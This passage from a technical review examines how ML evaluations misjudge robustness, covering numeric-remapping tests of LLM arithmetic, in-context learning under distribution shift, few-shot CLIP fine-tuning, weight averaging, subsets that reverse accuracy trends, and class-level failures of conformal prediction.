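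Without γ in the regression, only eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and including γ removed the significance for four of the eight. Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompt formats, two in plain language and two that asked for a Python function. Five of the eight models had no significant drop with any of these formats. With the code formats, only Phi-3.5-mini-instruct still had a significant drop, and it was barely significant (p = 0.0495). The other drops may not have been zero, since 100 templates are too few to detect small ones.

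Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results lose significance under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that understands a question should still solve it when the names are changed, so any variation in its results is a failure of reasoning. That is a reasonable standard for reliability, but a model can be unreliable without having memorized anything.

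### Numeric remapping

GSM-Symbolic needed people to write the templates. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the process. They started from questions that GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI, had answered correctly, and used the same model to generate the variants:

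1. **Formula.** The model writes the solution as a formula with named variables. A program checks that the original numbers give the original answer.
2. **Limits.** The model lists which numbers may change and under what conditions, such as staying whole or positive.
3. **New numbers.** The model proposes new values, and the program calculates the new answer from the formula.
4. **New text.** The model lists the exact phrases to replace, including later mentions of the same quantity, and the program replaces them.
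5. **Audit.** Further automatic checks discard variants with leftover old numbers, garbled text or an answer that doesn't match the formula.

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72 clips. In the variant, she sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36.

The procedure kept 732 of 1,885 questions from GSM8K, 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS and 570 of 593 from MultiArith. The last two are older collections of mostly shorter problems. Google's Gemma4 (31B), DeepSeek-R1 (70B) and GPT-OSS then answered the variants. None of them is among the strongest models of 2026. The table compares their accuracy on the variants with their accuracy on the full sets of originals, including questions that GPT-OSS got wrong:

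| Model | Dataset | All originals | Variants | Reported drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 | GSM8K | 81.35% | 74.18% | 25.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 82.95% | 80.60% | 19.40 |
| GPT-OSS | GSM8K | 94.25% | 87.84% | 12.16 |
| Gemma4 | MAWPS | 94.47% | 98.25% | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MAWPS | 88.43% | 96.62% | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | MAWPS | 95.94% | 98.81% | 1.19 |
| Gemma4 | MultiArith | 97.83% | 98.42% | 1.58 |
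| DeepSeek-R1 | MultiArith | 95.67% | 98.25% | 1.75 |
| GPT-OSS | MultiArith | 98.83% | 100.00% | 0.00 |

Barker and colleagues measure every drop from 100%, because GPT-OSS had solved all the source questions. Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 had probably missed some of them, so this baseline probably overstates their drops. Compared with its score on all the GSM8K originals, Gemma4 lost only 7 points, but this probably understates its drop, because questions that GPT-OSS can solve tend to be easier. On MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models did better on the variants than on the full set of originals. Gemma4's true drop on GSM8K is therefore probably between 7 and 26 points, and DeepSeek-R1's between 2 and 19.

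For GPT-OSS, 100% is the right baseline, but it comes from a single run, and a model that solves a question once may fail on it the next time. GPT-OSS missed just under 6% of all the original GSM8K questions, so on a second run it would probably miss no more than that share of the questions it had already solved. Unless the 732 retained questions were unusually hard, this variation between runs explains at most about half of its 12-point drop.

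The rest may not be memorization. A fifth is a less convenient fraction than a half, and the study doesn't measure how hard the new calculations are. Nobody systematically checked the variants by hand, so some may have wrong reference answers. Some outputs may also have been cut off before the final answer. An evaluator could narrow down the causes by rerunning each model on the original questions and by giving it the calculations from the variants without the story.

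## What a few examples can and cannot correct

When a model does badly on a task, the usual remedy is to give it a few solved examples, either in the prompt or as training data for a small update to its weights. This works well when the model already has the ability and the examples only have to show which task the user means. Examples help much less with kinds of input they don't include, and a small set often leaves out the rare kinds.

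### Recognising a task or learning a new one

*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes skill recognition, which is choosing a function the model already acquired in pretraining, from skill learning, which is fitting a new one. Suppose a prompt contains four customer messages labelled "billing" or "delivery". The model has seen plenty of text sorted by topic, so recognition is enough. If the company instead labels its messages "A" and "B" by a private rule, the model has to learn that rule from the examples.

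Recognition has a simple Bayesian description:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(answer | c, prompt) · P(c | prompt)

The examples change P(c | prompt), the weight on each task c known from pretraining. A task that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero however many examples of it the prompt contains, so recognition alone can never produce a new task. Users can check whether a model is relying on recognition or learning by swapping the labels in the examples. According to Mao and colleagues, unchanged accuracy indicates that the model is using its pretraining knowledge, while a drop indicates that it is learning from the labels.

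Researchers study the question with small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they train from scratch so that they can control the pretraining data. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg et al. (2022) trained such networks on sequences of inputs and outputs, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), ..., with a different function f in each sequence. The network had to predict the next output. After training on linear functions, it predicted the outputs of new linear functions about as well as least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, with no change to its weights. Other networks learned decision trees and small neural networks in the same way.

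Those experiments drew the training and test functions from the same class. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, mixed several classes. They trained a transformer on dense linear functions, in which all 20 coefficients are non-zero, and on sparse ones, in which only two are. Given 16 examples, it was nearly as accurate on each class as a transformer trained on that class alone. This requires the model to distinguish the classes, because 16 examples are too few to determine 20 unknown coefficients but usually enough to determine two, if the model has identified the function as sparse.

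The same method did poorly when a transformer trained only on sparse linear functions was tested on dense linear ones. Another transformer, trained on straight lines and sine waves, predicted each of them well. Its predictions for a weighted sum of the two were reasonable when one dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining data cover than on a general ability to learn. Their transformer had 9.5 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

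### When training on varied tasks is enough

More varied pretraining can move a model from choosing among known functions to fitting new ones. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and foundation models, describes this transition for linear regression. The network behaves as if it were choosing among the functions it trained on until task diversity exceeds a critical level. Its predictions then approach those of ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients and works for any linear function. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition also occurs when the pretraining tasks share a structure, whatever the distribution of the test tasks.

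Much of this work counted training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a region of the task space out of training. Each of their linear functions has ten coefficients that form a vector of length one, so every function is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained 12 transformers, each on the functions within a certain angle of one fixed direction, and tested them on functions from all parts of the sphere, with 50 examples in each prompt.

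Transformers trained on angles below about 120° were accurate only inside the region they were trained on, while those trained on larger angles were accurate everywhere, even on functions that pointed almost the opposite way. With noisy labels, the transition came at about 135°.

In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so the region within 120° of one point covers about 94% of the surface, and the region within 135° covers more than 99%. So the transformers that worked everywhere had trained on nearly the whole space. Transformers trained within 45°, which is less than 1% of the surface, still generalised somewhat, doing better outside their region than an ideal Bayesian learner would. Such a learner assigns zero probability to functions outside the region, so it can only pick the nearest one inside it.

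Narrow training did help the specialised transformers beat least squares when they had only a few examples from their own region, because it left them fewer functions to choose from. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found a related trade-off. Pretraining distributions with more weight on unusual tasks helped a model pick the right task under a shift, but made it less accurate when it had little data.

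Theory adds two qualifications. According to *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), a model can learn a general solution early in training and later replace it with a specialised one, so the length of training matters as well as its variety. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, distinguish unfamiliar instructions from unfamiliar tasks. Under their assumptions, enough examples can outweigh an instruction unlike any in pretraining, provided the task itself is familiar. An unfamiliar task may still be possible if someone can split it into familiar steps. Users therefore have good reason to add examples when an oddly worded instruction gives poor results, though splitting up the task may work better if it is truly new.

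### Queries unlike the examples

Even a model that can fit any linear function needs examples that determine the right one. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) defines a query shift as a difference between the distribution of the examples in the prompt and that of the new input, called the query. Suppose the true function is y = 2x₁ + x₂, and every example lies on the x₁ axis:

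(1, 0) → 2, (2, 0) → 4, (3, 0) → 6

The query is (0, 1), and the right answer is 1. The examples show that the coefficient of x₁ is 2, but x₂ is zero in all of them, so they fit equally well with any coefficient for x₂. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, derived what the best possible model does in this situation. If the labels contain no noise and the coefficients in pretraining followed a standard normal distribution, it predicts

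ŷ = x_query · X⁺y

Here X holds the example inputs, y holds their labels, and X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X. The product X⁺y is the minimum-norm fit, the shortest coefficient vector that matches all the examples. In this case it is (2, 0), so the prediction is 0.

| Examples in the prompt | Coefficients that fit | Minimum-norm fit | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on the x₁ axis | 2 for x₁, anything for x₂ | (2, 0) | 0 |
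| 1,000 on the x₁ axis | 2 for x₁, anything for x₂ | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3 | 2 for x₁, 1 for x₂ | (2, 1) | 1 |

A single example off the axis solves the problem, but adding more examples on the axis doesn't help, even going from three to a thousand. Zero is the wrong value for the missing coefficient here, though it is a sensible guess because positive and negative values were equally common in pretraining. Garg and colleagues found that trained transformers also predicted zero when the query was at right angles to all the examples.

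A real model falls back on whatever pretraining makes most likely. Twelve labelled daytime photographs in a prompt carry little information about which features to trust at night, so the model's answer for a night photograph depends mostly on its pretraining. If pretraining left the model weak on night photographs, it probably stays weak. The examples may help a little, because day and night photographs have more in common than two perpendicular axes do.

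*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* also proves that a simplified one-layer transformer tolerates very different queries given many examples that vary in every direction, but fails if the examples differ in scale from those in pretraining. Doubling all the inputs makes its prediction four times too large, while least squares would still be correct. Larger transformers trained on inputs of varying scale did better, but fell short of least squares when the variance was nine times as large as in training.

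The order of the examples can affect the answer too, although it contains no information about the function. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave every example the same position code, so that the transformer had less information about their order. Under shifted inputs and noisy labels, this version stayed close to least squares, while the ordinary version got worse. Users can't make that change to a commercial model, but they can reorder the examples and see whether the answer changes.

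### Choosing examples for a new hospital

*Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested how the choice of examples affects results on medical images, mainly with Google's Gemini. One dataset, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides, some with tumours, from five hospitals. The model had to classify a slide from one hospital after seeing one labelled slide from the others, which is a query shift. The other datasets were chest X-rays of pneumonia (COVID), skin lesions (HAM10000) and chest X-rays of 15 conditions (NIH-Chest).

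The researchers compared three ways of choosing the example. They took one at random, or took the slide with the most similar CLIP embedding, or did the same with an encoder that they had first trained on labelled pictures from the other hospitals. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

| Choice of example | Camelyon17 | COVID | HAM10000 | NIH-Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 54.2% | 52.8% | 32.6% | 13.3% |
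| Random | 53.9% | 44.5% | 25.7% | 9.0% |
| Most similar, ordinary CLIP | 59.9% | 51.7% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Most similar, specially trained encoder | 62.8% | 54.2% | 40.9% | 13.4% |

On Camelyon17, one random example was worse than none at three of the five hospitals. The average loss of 0.3 points is well within the variation between runs, so we can conclude only that a random example didn't help. The losses were larger on the other datasets. The paper's text reports drops of 4.2 points on HAM10000 and 3.7 on NIH-Chest, while its tables imply drops of 6.9 and 4.3.

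Randomly chosen examples can also help. On HAM10000, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus improved with every method of selecting examples, including random selection. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and each test used a subset of only 450 images.

One of Zhou and colleagues' arguments for careful selection is weaker than it looks. They tried 50 different examples with each of 77 slides from one hospital. For 73 of the slides, at least one example led to the right answer, which they present as a potential gain of 40 points. But because there are only two possible answers, guessing at random 50 times per slide would almost certainly give at least one right answer for all 77.

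Most of the improvement in the main result may come from the labelled slides used to train the encoder that selects the examples. With up to seven examples chosen by this encoder, Gemini's accuracy on Camelyon17 rose by 34.2 points over using no examples. A CLIP encoder trained in a similar way on the other hospitals' slides, and used directly as a classifier, gained 32.4 points without Gemini. If the chosen examples mostly share the correct label, Gemini can do well by copying it. A user with only a few labelled pictures can't train such an encoder. Selecting by ordinary CLIP similarity doesn't require this training, but it helped on only one of the four datasets.

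### Misleading cues and wrong labels in the prompt

Examples can also point to the wrong rule. If a prompt shows eight waterbirds on water and eight landbirds on land, "look at the bird" and "look at the background" both fit all 16 examples. One waterbird on land would rule out "look at the background". If 10% of the birds have an unusual background, a random set of 16 contains no such bird about 19% of the time.

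Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to classify the Waterbirds pictures from labelled examples in the context (*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*). Conventional training produced a model that ignored the examples. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about the same with 512 examples as with two. Every training sequence had the same task, so the model could store the solution in its weights.

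To force the model to use the examples, the researchers shuffled the components of the image embeddings differently in each sequence. The model then learned from context, but still did about five points worse on the worst combination than on the common ones. When they made the background cue stronger, it helped to train on sequences in which the cue matched the label in the examples but not in the queries, so that relying on it no longer worked. This model matched or beat standard methods on Waterbirds, but did not generalise to new tasks with other misleading cues. Training on many synthetic tasks extended the benefit to new tasks of a similar kind. The researchers built these models for this purpose, so the results show what examples can do after suitable training, not how often a commercial model follows a misleading cue.

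Wrong labels are a different problem, because more examples can reduce the error they cause. Suppose the function is again y = 2x₁ + x₂, and we have four examples at (1, 0), three correctly labeled 2 and one labeled 6. Least squares gives x₁ a coefficient of 3, the average of the four labels. Adding 96 correct examples at the same point would lower that coefficient to 2.04, but the coefficient of x₂ would still be undetermined.

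Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, tried to reduce the effect of noisy labels without adding examples. A transformer's attention step sets how much weight each part of the prompt gets. It divides the attention scores by a temperature τ before applying a softmax, so a higher τ spreads the weight more evenly. This τ is separate from the temperature setting that many commercial models offer, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In Demir and Doğan's simplified transformer, the best τ rises with the noise in the labels, and the higher τ reduces the examples' influence on the answer. They report that adjusting τ also improved question answering with noisy examples for two older models, GPT-2 and Llama2-7B.

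### Training on a few examples

Users who have access to a model's weights can train on the examples instead of putting them in a prompt. The option that changes the model least is a linear probe, the small classifier on fixed embeddings introduced earlier. When OpenAI fitted one to CLIP with all of ImageNet's training pictures in 2021, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. A probe trained on 16 pictures per class matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust.

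Learned prompts keep CLIP's encoders fixed too. *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (2026) describes the method. The user starts with a few labelled pictures per class, and training adjusts a list of numbers that stands in front of every class name, in place of words such as "a photo of a". Adapters are small trainable modules added to a fixed model. *Beyond Class Tokens* (2025) compares both kinds of method with its own, BCT-CLIP, after training on 16 ImageNet pictures per class:

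| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp (learned prompt) | 63.0% | 55.4% | 34.7% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 63.6% | 55.7% | 35.7% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 65.5% | 56.7% | 36.0% |
| BCT-CLIP | 66.4% | 57.8% | 36.5% |

The comparison has no zero-shot row, but its scores are in the range of CLIP's ResNet-50 version, which reached 59.9% on ImageNet, 52.6% on ImageNet-V2 and 35.5% on sketches without examples in the earlier comparison with a standard ImageNet model. If both comparisons used the same CLIP model, CoOp gained about three points on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 and lost about one on sketches, while BCT-CLIP gained 6.5, 5.2 and 1.0 points. Training on photographs would then help mostly with photographs, even for the best method in the table.

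These methods also differ in how they handle classes that had no examples. A linear probe has one output per training class, so it can't predict any other. A learned prompt works with any class name, because the user can put the same learned vectors in front of a new one. But training adjusted those vectors only to separate the original classes, so they may not work well on new ones. A user who expects to add classes later should first compare the learned prompt with a handwritten one on those classes.

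Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. The table shows results for a CLIP ViT-B/16 from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026). The fine-tuned model trained on ImageNet, not on a few examples, so the effect is probably larger than it would be after a small update. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that earlier models got wrong. The last column shows WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

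| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.35% | 81.30% | 82.50% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.90% | 70.60% | 73.10% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.30% | 45.10% | 51.60% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.60% | 65.60% | 75.10% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.10% | 36.60% | 47.60% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points and lowered it on ImageNet-R by 12. The paper's average over ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R fell only from 62.60% to 60.43%, because the gain on ImageNet-V2 offset most of the losses. Someone who tested the fine-tuned model only on ordinary photographs would see only an improvement.

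*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) attributes such losses to changes in the features that CLIP learned in pretraining, and proposes penalising those changes during fine-tuning. The damage is usually partial. Crabbé and colleagues found that, for almost all pretraining datasets, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet kept substantial effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under shift than their ImageNet accuracy predicts. They also found that many robust CLIP models have a few embedding components with values far above the rest, and that these outliers disappeared after fine-tuning. In models between the original and the fine-tuned one, the outliers' strength correlated closely with effective robustness, although this may not reveal the cause.

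### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT needs no further training. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model has the weights

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where α lies between 0 and 1. For a linear classifier on fixed embeddings, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Suppose α is 0.5 and the picture is a drawing of a cat. The original classifier gives "cat" a score of 3 and "dog" a score of 1. The fine-tuned one, which trained only on photographs, gives "cat" 1 and "dog" 2. The averaged scores are 2 and 1.5, so the answer is "cat" again. In a deep network the two kinds of averaging are not identical, but the example shows how the original model can correct an error that fine-tuning introduced.

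In the table above, averaging recovered most of the losses on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on the other three test sets. The averaged model still scored 2.5 points below the zero-shot model on each of the first two, so a user whose pictures resemble those sets would do better without fine-tuning. Averaging also can't add an ability that neither model has. If the original CLIP does badly on night photographs and the fine-tuning data contain none, the averaged model will probably do badly on them too.

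Recent few-shot methods try to avoid the damage by changing the model less. LoRA, a widely used method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them. *VeFA* (2025) compares LoRA, learned prompts and adapters with its own method, which adjusts the model's features using a quarter as many trainable parameters as LoRA. It reports higher average accuracy than LoRA with one, four and 16 pictures per class, and better robustness on all seven datasets with 16. As with BCT-CLIP, the developers of the winning method ran the comparison. Neither comparison measures accuracy on slices that nobody had thought to test.

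### The chance that 16 examples miss a slice

Few-shot methods can only use what the examples contain. If a slice makes up a share p of the data and a user draws n examples at random, the probability that none of them comes from the slice is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a slice makes up 3% of inputs and a user draws 16 examples at random, the chance that none come from the slice is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%.

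| Share of the data | 16 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.5% | less than 0.1% |

Drawing an input from the slice does not reveal the blind spot either. In the earlier example of a photo classifier, night photographs made up 3% of the inputs and the model got 60% of them wrong. A randomly drawn photograph therefore has a 1.8% chance of being a misclassified night photograph, and a set of 16 has only a 25% chance of containing at least one. Even then, the user sees one mistake and has no evidence that it belongs to a pattern. Mistakes on other photographs are more common in such a set because they make up 64% of all errors.

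In image classification, "16-shot" usually means 16 pictures per class, so a task with ten classes has 160 pictures. On average, about five of them will be night photographs, and the chance of having none is below 1%. If a user sets five night photographs aside as a test, a model with a true accuracy of 40% on such pictures still gets at least three right about 32% of the time, so it may appear to handle them well. If the user trains on them instead, the model's accuracy on those pictures doesn't show how accurate it will be on new ones.

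All these figures assume that the examples come from the data the model will be used on. If the user took all 16 by day, they include no night photographs, and adding more from the same source won't help. For the security firm whose photographs are 30% night shots, 16 random examples from its own cameras would have only a 0.3% chance of including no night shots.

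## Averages and scoring rules that misstate robustness

A set of 16 examples often misses a weak slice, but an evaluator with thousands of labelled examples can also miss one by looking only at an average. Some scoring rules instead make a model look less robust than it is, because they count correct answers as wrong.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

On many pairs of test sets, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher accuracy under shift. This trend seems to imply that models seldom rely on spurious cues, since a model that owed its ID accuracy to such cues should do worse on shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the trend often comes from pooling different kinds of examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for examples on which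 the trend reverses:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different classifiers on the same data, and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Record whether each classifier labels each shifted example correctly, as Z_ij = 1 or 0 for classifier i and example j.
3. Choose a number S, and look for the S examples that give the lowest correlation, across classifiers, between ID accuracy and accuracy on those examples.

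There are far too many subsets to try them all. The researchers therefore give each example a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step to minimise

corr(acc_ID, acc_s) + λ · (S − Σ_j s_j)²

Here acc_s is the weighted accuracy on the shifted examples, which for classifier i is Σ_j Z_ij s_j / Σ_j s_j. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly. The researchers used 60% of the classifiers for this search and 20% to choose its settings, then computed the reported correlations on the remaining 20%.

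In one test, 1,800 classifiers were trained on four public collections of chest X-rays to detect any abnormality, then tested under shift on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.86 on the full fifth collection, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 X-rays (77%). The paper also lists a correlation of −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14, so the sign of the correlation is more certain than its strength.

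An invented example with two classifiers shows how most of a test set can reverse the trend without changing the overall result:

| X-rays | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| ID test set | 70% | 80% |
| Selected 55,000 | 76% | 74% |
| Other 16,433 | 40% | 60% |
| All 71,433 | 67.7% | 70.8% |

Someone who compares overall accuracy will choose B, even though it is less accurate than the other classifier on 77% of the shifted X-rays. But the gap on that subset is only two points, and both classifiers are more accurate there than on the rest. A negative correlation measures how consistently the ranking reverses, not how much accuracy is lost. The selected X-rays are therefore not necessarily a blind spot, because a blind spot must have an error rate well above the average.

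Difficult images explain only part of the reversal. In subsets of 55,000 X-rays, the correlation was 0.84 both for random selections and for the images that the classifiers most often got wrong. In subsets of 10,000, it was 0.84 for random selections, −0.37 for the most misclassified images and −0.99 for the images OODSelect chose. The correlation on the most misclassified X-rays fell as low as −0.44, although Salaudeen and colleagues describe the correlation on the most misclassified images as close to zero.

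The size of the reversed subset varied between datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. These figures come from the paper's detailed results and differ slightly from those above. The last column is a rank correlation, which a few extreme classifiers cannot dominate.

| Shifted data | Share selected | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
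|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife camera pictures | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

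Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and the comments. But the rank correlation stays positive for hospital 5 and the sketches, so a few unusual classifiers may account for the reversal there.

With so many examples to choose from, a search would probably find a reversed subset in any dataset for the classifiers it used, because some examples will fit the pattern by luck. A lucky pattern should disappear with classifiers that played no part in the search, but on the X-rays the reversal persisted. It also persisted, in a weaker form, when the search used some families of architecture and the test used others. The share of abnormal X-rays was almost the same in the subset as in the full set, so the search had not simply picked out one class. On the sketches, the search found almost nothing.

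Testing on new classifiers does not check whether the examples are labeled correctly. On mislabeled examples, a better classifier will more often give the true answer and be marked wrong, which also produces a negative correlation. Wrong labels can hardly explain a subset of 77%, but they could contribute to a small one.

Checking this requires describing what the selected examples have in common and collecting new ones that share it, but the descriptions so far are too weak for that. A label for certain conditions of the lung lining applied to 68% of the selected X-rays, but also to 61% of all the X-rays. For the sketches, a language model suggested "extreme weather conditions" as the common feature. Salaudeen and colleagues call such automatic descriptions inconsistent and say that some spurious cues may have no description that people would understand.

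All of these results come from classifiers trained for the task. On the same subsets, zero-shot image-text models showed positive correlations, from 0.62 on the everyday photographs to 1.00 on the tissue slides. This doesn't show that zero-shot models avoid spurious cues, because they were not trained specifically on the ID data, and both sets may differ from their pretraining data or both may have been in it. Finding where the ranking of zero-shot models reverses would require repeating the search with a large collection of them.

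### Prediction sets that miss whole classes

Conformal prediction expresses a classifier's uncertainty by returning a set of labels large enough to contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right label. This differs from failure coverage, the share of failure modes that a search has found, and neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates.

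The usual version needs a calibration set of labelled pictures and works in three steps:

1. **Score.** For each calibration picture, measure how poorly the true label fits. A common score, APS, adds up the probabilities of the true label and of every label that the model ranks above it.
2. **Threshold.** Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the acceptable share of misses. With 99 pictures and α = 0.1, k is 90.
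3. **Set.** For a new picture, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and the model gives a new picture probabilities of 60% for "cat", 25% for "dog", 10% for "fox" and 5% for "wolf". The scores are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00, so the set contains "cat" and "dog".

If the new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, average coverage is at least 1 − α. Formally, the pictures must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee does not extend to shifted data or to each class separately. If 50 of 1,000 equally common classes had zero coverage and the rest had 95%, the average would still be about 90%.

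Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested this with zero-shot image-text models. They set the threshold on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, with a 90% target, then applied it to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches per class.

With only 50 sketches, a class's measured coverage can fall below 90% by chance. The researchers therefore simulated a method whose true coverage is exactly 90% for every class and recorded the lowest measured coverage among the classes. This minimum was below 70% in only 2.5% of the simulations, so they used 70% as the noise floor. The table shows the results for four ViT-B/16 models. Google's SigLIP was trained to judge each image-caption pair separately.

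| Model | Accuracy | Average coverage | Worst class | Classes below 70% | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 48.3% | 86.2% | 0% | 11.8% | 26.7 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 56.1% | 86.2% | 0% | 12.2% | 14.3 |
| SigLIP | 66.3% | 86.6% | 0% | 10.2% | 9.4 |
| CLIP, DFN-2B | 61.4% | 84.3% | 0% | 14.5% | 7.4 |

On average, the prediction sets contained the right label about 86% of the time, slightly below the 90% target. But in at least one class they never contained it, and about one class in nine fell below the noise floor. Accuracy rose from 48% for the smallest CLIP model to 61% for the largest, while the share of classes below the floor fell only from 12% to 11%.

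The average stays high because of the pictures the model classifies correctly. The set contained the right label 97–99% of the time when the model's top label was right, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. Classes the model usually gets wrong therefore have low coverage. On sketches, the correlation between coverage and accuracy across classes was 0.68–0.72.

It is hard to predict a class's coverage on sketches from photographs alone. Four measurements on ImageNet photographs (each class's coverage, accuracy, confidence and probability for the true label) had correlations of only 0.06–0.19 with coverage on sketches. These correlations may be weak partly because of noise, since ImageNet has just 50 validation photographs per class. Sharma and Dutta also point out that a more elaborate predictor might do better.

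They then tried several repairs, here for OpenAI's CLIP:

| Method | Data from sketches | Average coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all classes | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| A threshold for each class | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| A threshold for each group of similar classes | none | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the scores of a whole batch | unlabelled | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
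| A threshold for each class | labelled | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT restored the average to almost 90% but left the worst class at zero, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would think it had worked. Raising the target to 99.9% did not help much either. The sets then contained 453 of the 1,000 classes on average, and the worst class still reached only 31%.

Only labelled sketches substantially raised the worst class's coverage, to 75%. Sharma and Dutta describe this as still below target, but the shortfall may be noise. With 50 pictures per class, the lowest measured coverage among 1,000 classes would typically be about 74%, even if every class had a true coverage of 90%.

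Labeling examples of every class takes a lot of work. With five examples per class, k is ⌈6 × 0.9⌉ = 6, but there are only five scores, so the method has to return all 1,000 classes. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage for the worst class reached about 53%. An option that needs less labeling is to act only on pictures with small prediction sets and pass the rest to a person. Among pictures with sets of up to five classes, coverage was 88% for CLIP and 90% for SigLIP. These pictures made up 47% of the sketches for CLIP and 74% for SigLIP. This approach avoids many of the hard pictures but does not show which classes they belong to.

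The gap between the average and the worst class can also appear without any shift. Sharma and Dutta repeated the test on Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car, and Food-101, which has 101 dishes, with calibration and test pictures from the same dataset:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Average coverage | Worst class | Noise floor | Classes below floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars, CLIP | 64.4% | 90.2% | 18% | 56% | 3.0% |
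| Stanford Cars, OpenCLIP | 88.1% | 90.4% | 41% | 56% | 0.9% |
| Stanford Cars, SigLIP | 90.8% | 90.4% | 52% | 56% | 0.3% |
| Food-101, CLIP | 88.4% | 90.3% | 80% | 80% | 0.4% |

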